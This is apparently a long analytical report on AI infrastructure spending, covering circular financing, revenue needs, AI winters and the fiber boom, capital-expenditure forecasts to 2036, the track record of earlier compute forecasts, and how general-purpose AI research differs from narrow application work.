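The Bank of England's Financial Stability Report described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which signs a contract to rent a data center. The data center's owner then borrows against that contract to buy the chip maker's chips. All three companies would report healthy business, but only the developer's customers would bring in money from outside. If those customers spent less than expected, the investment, the contract and the loan would lose value together. The Bank also warned that share prices, despite recent falls, still looked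 "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI earning the profits investors expect.

Estimates of the yearly revenue needed to justify the investment in AI vary widely. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia put it at $600 billion. He took an expected $150 billion a year of Nvidia sales, doubled it to cover the rest of the data center, and doubled it again because the companies that use the chips need a margin of about half. In September 2025, the consulting firm Bain said the industry would need $2 trillion a year by 2030, based on capital spending of about $500 billion a year and the revenue cloud companies normally need to support that much spending. Two months later, analysts at JPMorgan calculated that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would take $650 billion a year. In September 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated the revenue needed at about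 $300 billion a year.

Much of the disagreement comes from how much capital an estimate includes and whether it allows for running costs. Wachter and Wachter assume that each dollar of capital must bring in 40 cents a year to cover wear and investors' returns, and this assumption produces almost the same spread. The table applies it to their capital expenditure figures, in billions of dollars.

| Spending to repay | Capital | Revenue needed without running costs | Revenue needed if running costs take half |
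|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 only | 755 | 302 | 604 |
| 2024 to 2026 | 1,362 | 545 | 1,090 |
| 2024 to 2027 | 2,452 | 981 | 1,962 |

The lowest result matches Goldman's figure and the highest is close to Bain's, although either firm may have reasoned differently. The table somewhat overstates the need because it includes warehouses and offices and ignores the wear on equipment bought in earlier years. Still, an estimate is often low only because it counts a single year's data centers.

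Actual revenue is below all of these figures. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $131 billion a year, and only part of that reaches the companies that own the data centers. Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on it in 2026. Their combined $90 billion is less than a third of even Goldman's figure. Google and Meta also earn money from AI through better advertising, but they don't report how much. If AI revenue kept growing as it did in 2026, it would pass $300 billion within about a year. Reaching $2 trillion would probably require AI to do a large share of ordinary office work.

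### Choosing to slow down

Public opposition may also slow this growth. On November 3, 2026, American voters opposed data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

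When a town rejects a data center, the developer usually builds it elsewhere, so 41 such votes have little direct effect on national capacity. They matter more where good grid connections are scarce. If a company has waited two years for a connection and then loses the site, it may have to start waiting again.

Electricity prices will partly determine whether the opposition spreads. The IEA argues that data centers needn't raise them. In a region with spare power plants, a large and steady customer can help pay for the plants and lower everyone's bills, but where supply is already tight, new demand can force the region to build more and push bills up. The places with the most data centers often need new plants and power lines.

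National regulation could restrict growth much more than local votes could, for example by capping the compute used in a training run. Recent international agreements haven't gone nearly that far. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising outside testing "where appropriate" but setting no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed it, as The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

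Leaders of some AI companies have said publicly that AI development should slow down. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that such statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* reports that Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks on safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work needn't wait for an exemption. Companies may be sued if they agree to slow down, but a company that does so alone may lose customers to its rivals. Even if the government allowed an agreement, each company would be tempted to spend more than it had agreed to.

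A voluntary slowdown might not reduce research resources much. It seems more likely to delay releases than to leave data centers idle. Anthropic can't cancel most of its infrastructure contracts, so it must pay for the chips whether or not it trains larger models on them, and it could use them for safety research or to serve customers. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, yet the company's expected cash use for the year rose.

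### The AI winters

Funders have turned away from AI before, in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods researchers call AI winters. Even before then, in 1966, a committee advising the US government found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. Government agencies, which had spent about $20 million on machine translation, largely stopped funding it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to deliver what its researchers had promised. Methods that worked on small puzzles failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council then limited its support for AI to a few universities.

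In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from DARPA, the military's research agency. From 1969, Congress pressed it to fund work with a clear military use. DARPA wanted a system that pilots could talk to. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one that understood spoken English only if the words came in a particular order, and DARPA ended the $3-million-a-year program in 1974, according to Daniel Crevier's history *AI* (1993).

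Businesses were central to the second winter. In the 1980s they bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and often ran them on special computers called Lisp machines. The rules proved expensive to maintain. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same software for less, and the market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars a year, collapsed. DARPA's Strategic Computing program spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, as Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe in *Strategic Computing* (2002), but a new director of the agency's computing office cut its AI work sharply from 1987. Japan ended its Fifth Generation project in 1992 without the reasoning machines it had hoped for.

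These sums are tiny by current standards. Even adjusted for inflation, a year's sales of Lisp machines would cover less than a day of the hyperscalers' planned spending in 2026. The cuts during the winters devastated particular laboratories and companies, but the field kept growing. Muehlhauser and Sinick found that the number of AI publications grew rapidly through both winters.

Some of the causes of the earlier AI winters could recur. A handful of funders supplied most of the money then, so one official's change of mind could close a laboratory. Today five companies are building most of the computing capacity, and two developers account for much of the demand for it. Lisp machines lost to cheaper computers that were good enough, and frontier models could lose customers to cheaper models in the same way. The big difference is revenue. DARPA had no income from speech recognisers when the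 research disappointed it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would still receive tens of billions of dollars a year from customers if investors became less enthusiastic.

### Lessons from the fiber boom

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s is a closer match for present spending. After Congress opened the American market to more competition in 1996, companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. Many relied on a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the claimed rate but only eightfold at the measured rate.

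Meanwhile, engineers were learning to send many colours of light through a single fiber, so each cable could carry far more traffic than its owner had planned. Prices collapsed and the borrowers couldn't repay their debts. When the network company Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, it listed $22.4 billion of assets. An investor later bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million.

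Like the fiber boom, AI combines borrowed money, rivals building for the same customers, and rapid gains in efficiency. If each AI task takes a tenth of the energy it took a year ago, a data center can serve ten times as many tasks, and its owner needs demand to keep up. Demand has kept up so far. Most of the new fiber lay unused in 2001, but the rental price of AI chips rose about 30% in 2026, which is strong evidence against a glut today. It is weaker evidence about 2028, when many of the data centers now on order will open.

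A crash in AI would leave behind less equipment worth using than the fiber boom did. Cable lasts for decades, and later internet companies got a great deal of capacity cheaply. If a quarter of AI capital wears out each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, only 56% of the present stock would remain two years after companies stopped buying, and 32% after four. Buildings, transformers and grid connections last much longer and are among the slowest things to obtain, so a later boom could get going faster than this one.

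Methods would survive a crash almost intact, because papers and trained models are cheap to store. Neural network research continued on small university budgets through the second AI winter and eventually produced deep learning. Expertise is harder to preserve, because researchers who lose their jobs may move into finance or another branch of software and fall behind within a few years.

Research would also get cheaper if demand for chips fell. A developer that halved its compute budget could run as many experiments as before if the price of a chip-hour dropped from $2 to $1. But if it also halved its payroll, it would have to lay off half its researchers unless they accepted lower pay.

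## Forecasts of spending to 2036 and how earlier ones did

Shortages of chips, power and credit will slow spending on AI at some point, but it isn't clear when, so forecasters start from the spending itself. They extend a trend, add up companies' plans, cap AI's share of the economy by comparison with earlier booms, or ask people who follow the industry. Nearly all of their figures are for capital expenditure. Spending on research compute in 2025 was at most about a tenth as large.

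### Extending a trend

If spending grows at a steady yearly rate g, then:

spending after n years = spending now × (1 + g)^n

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that any forecast should start by finding out how fast something has grown and why, then assume the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. The compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, and the cluster of chips that trains one will cost about $200 billion. A single model would cost much less, in the billions, because a developer uses the same cluster for several years.

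Extrapolated spending depends heavily on the starting year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* charts spending of $97 billion in 2020, $154 billion in 2023 and $777 billion in 2026. That is growth of 41% a year from 2020, or 72% a year from 2023. Over ten years, the lower rate multiplies spending by about 32 and the higher one by more than 200.

The largest training run, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's total compute, can't grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips forever. It now uses about 2.5% of that stock while it runs, and at Epoch AI's growth rates that share roughly doubles every year. It would reach 100% in five to six years, so the trend can last until 2030 but not until 2036.

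### Adding up companies' plans

Listed companies tell investors how much they intend to spend, and a forecaster can add up the announcements and estimate the rest. In *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (May 2026), the market research firm TrendForce used $190 billion for Microsoft, $180 billion to $190 billion for Google and $125 billion to $145 billion for Meta, and put Amazon at more than $230 billion. Its total for 2026, which also included Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, was about $830 billion.

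By October, TrendForce had raised the total to $957 billion, 106% more than in 2025, and it forecast more than $1.5 trillion for 2027. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that the firm raised its forecast for 2027 growth from 50% to 60%. 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026) lists three reasons for this change, all of which raise forecast spending without adding servers: TrendForce expects servers to cost more, shortages are pushing up component prices, and some suppliers want payment in advance.

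In the same forecast, the value of AI servers rises from $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while the number shipped rises by only 36%, so the average server would cost about 41% more. Some of the increase pays for faster machines, but much of it pays for scarce memory. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise by about 270% during 2026. Memory would make up 47% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027, according to the same report.

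That last figure is hard to believe. Even with total spending up by half, as TrendForce then expected, the companies would have 9% less money in 2027 for everything except memory, including processors, buildings and power equipment. 68% of $1.5 trillion is about $1 trillion, nearly as much as TrendForce's October forecast for all the servers sold in the world in 2027. Even if memory's true share is much lower, a dollar of capital expenditure in 2027 will buy less computing than the trend of earlier years suggests.

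In *Tracking Trillions* (2026), George Lee and Lucas Greenbaum of Goldman Sachs start from expected chip sales rather than company announcements. They take Wall Street's forecasts for Nvidia's data center sales, assume that these are 75% of all spending on AI processors, and work out the buildings and power plants the processors need. For example, a million of Nvidia's Rubin processors cost $80.5 billion, including the rest of their servers. They need 3.6 gigawatts, at 3,000 watts each plus 20% for cooling and other losses. Data centers for them cost $54 billion at $15 million a megawatt, and power plants cost $9 billion at $2,500 a kilowatt. The total is about $144 billion, or $40 billion a gigawatt.

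On this basis, Lee and Greenbaum get $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, with a total of $7.6 trillion over the six years. They call this a scenario and show how sensitive it is to its assumptions. The most important assumption is how long a chip stays worth running. A $50,000 chip that lasts five years costs its owner $10,000 a year, but if a much better chip makes it uneconomic after three, the cost is nearly $17,000 a year and the owner has to buy a replacement sooner. They treat the jump in memory prices as temporary, so their total may be too low if TrendForce is right that prices will stay high through 2027.

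### Capping AI's share of the economy

A country can't put all its output into one technology, so past booms may indicate how far this one can go:

spending = share of output × output

Goldman Sachs puts the peaks of earlier booms at 2% to 5% of GDP. eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says* identifies these booms as the railways, the electrification of the 1920s and the dot-com years. According to 龙 (2026), in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*, Goldman's strategists calculated in June that an AI build-out of 2% to 3% of GDP would bring the hyperscalers' spending to about $1.1 trillion in 2027. They based their upper estimate of $1.4 trillion on the cash the companies generate and the amount the bond market could lend them.

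In August, Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) extended the comparison to the whole world. The bank took the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, subtracted what they had spent in 2022, and added spending by private and foreign companies. It forecast a total of $1 trillion in 2026, or 0.9% of world output, rising to 1.4% in 2028. For the United States alone, it forecast 1.8% of national output in 2026 and 2.8% in 2028.

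The cap is very loose. 2% of the implied US GDP of about $32 trillion is $650 billion, while 5% of the implied world output of about $111 trillion is $5.6 trillion. The historical peaks were for single countries, and it isn't clear that the whole world would ever invest as large a share in one technology as Britain or the United States once did in railways.

Estimates of the peaks also vary. Slok's *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* puts the telecoms boom at only 1.2% of GDP in 2000 and the American housing boom at 6.6% in 2005. It also reports that analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend about 3% of US GDP each year from 2027 to 2029, well above the telecoms peak but less than half the housing peak. In August, Goldman's economists found AI investment well within the historical range. By September its strategists, who counted all the hyperscalers' spending, warned that in 2027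 this spending would take a larger share of GDP than any technology boom since the railways of the late nineteenth century.

### Asking people who follow the industry

Banks and investment firms employ analysts to forecast each large company's spending, and data services average these forecasts into a "consensus". In Vanguard's chart, the consensus for the hyperscalers rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays nearly flat, reaching $1.2 trillion in 2030. In a June commentary on Advisor Perspectives, the fund manager AllianceBernstein expects nearly $1.6 trillion in 2030 and mentions a technology chief executive who thinks spending could reach $4 trillion that year.

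This is weaker evidence than a survey of independent experts, because analysts start from the same company announcements that TrendForce adds up and read each other's reports. The flat line after 2027 may also be partly a forecasting habit, since the easiest choice for an analyst with no information about 2029 is to repeat the 2028 figure.

The forecasts compare as follows, in billions of dollars:

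| Forecast | Coverage | 2026 | 2027 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October 2026 | Nine companies | 957 | over 1,500 | – |
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | Five American companies | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 (2028) |
| Morgan Stanley, August 2026 | Cloud companies worldwide | – | 1,200 | – |
| AllianceBernstein, June 2026 | Five American companies | 768 | – | nearly 1,600 (2030) |
| Analysts' consensus | Hyperscalers | 777 | 1,100 | 1,200 (2030) |
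| Lee and Greenbaum, May 2026 | All AI infrastructure | 765 | – | 1,600 (2031) |

Goldman's September figures come from 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026) and Morgan Stanley's from 金融界's *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元* (2026). The forecasts differ mainly on growth. Morgan Stanley expects spending to grow 30% in 2027, Goldman 54% and TrendForce 60%. Goldman expects growth of only 12% in 2028.

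### Ten more years at 60%

TrendForce doesn't forecast beyond 2027. The next table shows what would happen if its 60% growth continued for ten years while nominal world output rose 5% a year from $111 trillion.

| Year | Spending ($ trillion) | World output ($ trillion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.96 | 111 | 0.9% |
| 2028 | 2.4 | 122 | 2% |
| 2030 | 6.3 | 135 | 5% |
| 2032 | 16 | 149 | 11% |
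| 2034 | 41 | 164 | 25% |
| 2036 | 105 | 181 | 58% |

If the trend continued, nine companies would be spending $105 trillion a year by 2036, close to today's entire world output. The trend would become impossible by 2034, when data centers would need all the world's investment, which is about a quarter of output and includes houses, roads, factories and ships.

Spending growth therefore has to slow within the decade unless world output grows extraordinarily fast. For $105 trillion to be 5% of world output in 2036, output would have to reach about $2,100 trillion, which requires growth of 34% a year. Some economists' models of full automation produce growth that fast. But automation would have to transform the economy by about 2031, when spending passes 5% of output, to fund the spending after that.

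### Three paths

These paths all start from TrendForce's $957 billion for 2026 and assume that world output grows 5% a year.

On the slow path, the analysts' consensus is right, and the American companies' spending levels off at between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027. They account for nearly 90% of spending by the nine companies in TrendForce's group, so the group spends about $1.3 trillion a year until 2030. After that, its spending grows at the same rate as the world economy.

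On the middle path, TrendForce's forecast for 2027 proves correct, and growth then halves each year, from 60% to 30%, 15% and 7.5%, before settling at 5%. Goldman expects a sharper slowdown than this in 2028.

On the fast path, spending grows 60% a year until 2031, when it reaches 5% of world output, the top of Goldman's historical range. It then stays at that share.

| Path | 2027 | 2030 | 2036 | Share of output, 2036 | Average yearly growth |
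|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $1.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion | 1% | 6% |
| Middle | $1.5 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $3.3 trillion | 1.8% | 13% |
| Fast | $1.5 trillion | $6.3 trillion | $9.0 trillion | 5% | 25% |

Even on the fast path, spending grows more slowly than the hyperscalers' spending did from 2020 to 2026, when it rose 41% a year. None of the paths includes a crash, which could put spending well below the slow path for several years.

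Compute would grow faster than spending. If chips again become 30% more cost-effective each year, the same money will buy about 14 times as much computation in 2036 as in 2026. On the slow path, the companies would then buy 25 times as much computation in 2036 as in 2026, and on the middle path nearly 50 times as much. If a tenth of the money still went to research, spending on research compute in 2036 would be about $170 billion on the slow path, $330 billion on the middle path and $900 billion on the fast path.

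Forecasts of physical capacity fit the two lower paths best. 中金在线's *高盛大幅上调全球数据中心容量预测* (2026) reports that in November Goldman raised its forecast for the world's data center capacity in 2030 from 217 to 273 gigawatts, compared with 103 gigawatts in 2025. Building the extra 170 gigawatts at $40 billion each would cost $6.8 trillion over five years. The slow path provides $6.2 trillion over the same period, the middle path $9.2 trillion and the fast path $15 trillion. This calculation leaves out the cost of replacing old chips, so the middle path fits reasonably well. The fast path would need more than twice the construction that Goldman expects, or very high prices.

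### OpenAI's trend of 2018

Extrapolation has a mixed record in AI. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, plotted the compute used in the largest training runs since 2012 and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months, growing about 11.5-fold a year. It rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend might well continue for some years.

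Replies soon pointed out that chips were improving much more slowly than compute was growing, so most of the growth had to come from larger budgets. If chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, the cost of the largest run would rise almost ninefold annually, from $10 million in 2018 to $5 trillion in 2024. Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018) estimated that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University called it unsustainable in a 2022 report, also titled *AI and Compute*.

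The predictions that growth in training compute would slow were right. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about a thousandth of the compute that the 2018 trend implied for that year. Growth had slowed almost as soon as Amodei and Hernandez published the trend, even earlier than Carey had allowed for. Their trend line also ended on a high point, because AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large run for its time.

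The error was almost entirely in spending, because the price of computation fell roughly as expected. But concluding from the replies that growth was nearly over would have been a worse mistake. Training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, which after a few years was enough to set off the present construction boom. Capital expenditure could likewise keep growing. Growth of 60% a year can't last until 2036, but 25% could, and it would still multiply spending ninefold.

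### Cotra's path for the largest training run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report estimating when AGI would become affordable. It is known as *Bio Anchors* because it estimated the compute needed for AGI from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain does. Cotra forecast how much a developer would spend on one training run, how cheap computation would get and how much methods would improve, then used these forecasts to estimate when a developer could afford a large enough run. The median estimate was in the early 2050s.

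She forecast that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. That would give about $6 billion in 2030 and $45 billion in 2036.

Cotra's forecast for 2025 was close, though probably a little high, since all of Anthropic's final training runs that year cost an estimated $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion together. Few people in 2020 expected a single run to cost nearly that much. Epoch AI's estimate for 2030, billions of dollars per model, is also close to Cotra's forecast.

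Astral Codex Ten's review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reaches a similar verdict, based on John Crox's comparison of the early forecasts with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation. Her main error was to put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when it turned out to be about 200%. She had relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. That is 68% a year, but Cotra lowered it because she expected slower progress on a broad system than on a narrow, well-defined problem. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

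An error of that size matters more than any plausible error about budgets. Suppose AGI needs a billion times as much effective compute as developers have now, and actual compute grows 3.6-fold a year. If methods improve by 30% a year, reaching AGI takes 13 years. If they improve by 200% a year, it takes under nine. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

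*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the review, blames a different parameter, the amount of compute AGI needs. It argues that estimating this was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can check that until someone builds AGI. Neither the review nor the reply blames the spending forecast, which seems to have been among the best parts of the report.

However, Cotra's path covered only the cost of one run, so its $1 billion figure was a poor guide to a leading developer's research budget. OpenAI alone spent about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that should have had ranges, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

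### Analysts' forecasts of capital expenditure

Wall Street's forecasts of hyperscalers' spending have been too low three years in a row. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20%. Actual growth exceeded 50% in both years, so spending was at least a quarter higher than analysts had expected.

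The error for 2026 is larger. The consensus for that year was $465 billion in the autumn of 2025 and $527 billion in December. It reached $667 billion early in 2026, according to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, and $794 billion by August, about 50% above the December figure. Goldman Sachs had noticed the pattern in December and suggested, by comparison with earlier booms, that spending might exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion. That would have put spending at up to $727 billion, about $70 billion below the August consensus.

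TrendForce's forecasts for 2026 moved in the same way.

| Date of forecast | Spending in 2026 | Growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $520 billion | 24% |
| November 2025 | $600 billion | 40% |
| February 2026 | $710 billion | 61% |
| May 2026 | $830 billion | 79% |
| August 2026 | $887 billion | 90% |
| October 2026 | $957 billion | 106% |

The first three rows come from TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) and *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026), and the August row comes from *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). TrendForce added ByteDance to the group in May, so the growth rates are more comparable than the totals.

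The companies also underestimated their own spending. AllianceBernstein calculates that they raised their spending plans by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026. Analysts added to the error by assuming that growth would soon slow. In late 2025, when the hyperscalers' spending was 75% higher than a year earlier, the consensus forecast was that growth would fall to 25% by the end of 2026.

Higher prices are part of the reason spending has exceeded forecasts, especially recently. Microsoft attributes about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in spending to higher component prices. Between August and October, TrendForce raised its forecast for spending in 2026 by 8%, but raised its forecast for AI server shipments by only about 1%.

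### Whether to raise today's forecasts

A forecast for 2027 modestly above the consensus seems justified. Analysts have already raised their consensus for that year from $920 billion in June to $1.1 trillion in September. If they are again a quarter too low, spending will reach about $1.4 trillion, which was Goldman's upper case in June. Goldman's economists also track indicators that could give early warning of a slowdown, such as imports of chip-making equipment into Taiwan and South Korea and the rental price of chips. In August, all of these were near the top of their range since 2022.

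But some forecasters have already made this correction. The five American companies' share of TrendForce's $1.5 trillion is about $1.35 trillion, and adding another quarter to that would apply the correction twice. The middle path for 2036 also starts from TrendForce's figure and is well above AllianceBernstein's forecast for 2030.

The case for raising the forecasts for 2036 is much weaker. The three years of underestimates all come from the same boom, so they are weaker evidence than three independent errors would be. In any boom, cautious forecasts are too low every year until the last one. A forecaster who learned from the telecoms boom of the late 1990s to raise every estimate by a quarter would have done worst in the crash that followed, when accuracy mattered most.

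The correction also gives implausibly large results when it compounds. If growth beat the slow path by 25% every year for ten years, spending in 2036 would be $16 trillion, or 9% of world output, a larger share than any of these booms reached in a single country. The record of earlier forecasts is a better reason to widen the range for 2036 than to move its centre.

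## How research on general-purpose systems differs from narrow application work

Spending forecasts don't show what kind of AI the money will buy, since a company can use the same data center to train a chatbot or to improve its advertising. To tell whether the field is turning to general-purpose systems, we also have to define "general", which people apply to methods, models and finished systems.

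A general method works in many fields, as deep learning does in speech recognition, medicine and games. A general model does many tasks with a single set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A general system is a deployed product that can take on new tasks without being rebuilt. It consists of a model and the software that manages the model's inputs, memory and permissions.

DeepMind's AlphaFold is a narrow system built with general methods. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and it can't translate or play chess. But AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, relies heavily on attention, a technique that lets a network learn which parts of its input are relevant to each other. Researchers first used attention for translation, and today's chatbots depend on it. Whether a budget for AlphaFold counts as general or narrow research therefore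 depends on whether we sort it by method or by product.

A system can also improve greatly without any change to the general model inside it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two versions of the surrounding software. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model.

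### From goal to release

AlphaFold 2, a narrow system, and OpenAI's GPT-4, a general-purpose one, illustrate how the two kinds of project differ, though both are exceptional. In a more typical narrow project, a few engineers at a bank improve a fraud detector.

DeepMind had a clear goal before it started working on predicting protein shapes. Every two years, a contest called CASP gives teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. Judges score the predictions out of 100, and a prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. OpenAI had no such goal for GPT-4. The nearest thing to a single target was the model's loss, but researchers can't tell from a low loss how good the model will be at a particular subject, such as tax law.

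DeepMind could train AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had collected in a public archive over several decades. Each one was a checked example of what AlphaFold had to predict. A developer of general models gathers text of every kind, most of which doesn't answer any particular question, and then adds practice tasks for the skills it wants the model to learn. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test of that name, points out that collecting knowledge of a field and building verifiers, programs that check answers, is expensive. It is much easier to write a verifier for software, which either passes its tests or fails them, than for a business plan.

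DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Even at peak speed, those cores would have done less than 8 × 10^21 operations. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, at least 2,500 times as many. A team working on a narrow application can therefore often retrain its whole system to test an idea, while a team at a frontier developer has to try the idea on small models and hope the result holds for the large one.

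AlphaFold 2 was simple to evaluate. It reached a median score of 92.4 at CASP in 2020, and biologists knew how to interpret that score. OpenAI gave GPT-4 dozens of exams and other tests and brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous abilities and other risks, but it still couldn't test every use that customers would find.

The main AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, while GPT-4's technical report credits well over 200 people. Scale explains part of the difference, but the projects also needed different skills. DeepMind needed people who understood proteins, whereas OpenAI needed engineers who could keep a huge training run going, as well as people to collect data, judge answers in many subjects, study misuse and run a service for the public.

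AlphaFold, a narrow system, was easier to hand over to users after release than GPT-4, a general-purpose one. In 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold's code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a database of about 350,000 predicted structures, which later grew to more than 200 million. A biologist can look up a protein there without running AlphaFold. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and then had to pay for inference and watch for misuse as long as it offered the model. Early customers used GPT-4 to teach languages and to search a bank's internal documents.

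### Measuring generality

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, problem or job that a computer program could describe, and it gives the agent rewards for doing well. The agent's score is a sum over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

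Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, which Legg and Hutter define as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

If a coin-guessing game takes 20 bits to describe and chess takes 500, the coin game counts 2^480 times as much as chess in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Beating Kasparov therefore adds almost nothing to Deep Blue's score. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, takes the best one nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. The learner scores higher because it does slightly better than chance in almost every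 environment.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to make a practical test by sampling random programs as environments. A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a one-letter command for chess, Deep Blue would score very well. Legg and Hutter expected the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the language was simple. But Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that the measure is "entirely subjective".

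The formula also leaves out how much the tasks matter to people and how much computation the agent uses. Legg and Hutter omitted computation on purpose, arguing that we don't usually judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights because it rejects the principle behind them, Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the data. The weights are also strange for a company choosing a research project, since a bank, for example, cares much more about complicated loan applications than about coin games.

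François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) measures how efficiently a system acquires skills instead of how many it has. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond what the system could handle using its priors and training. The value of each task is a matter of choice.

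Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. The second has priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.9, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 0.5. By this measure, the first system is four times as intelligent on this task, although a customer who saw only the finished work couldn't tell them apart.

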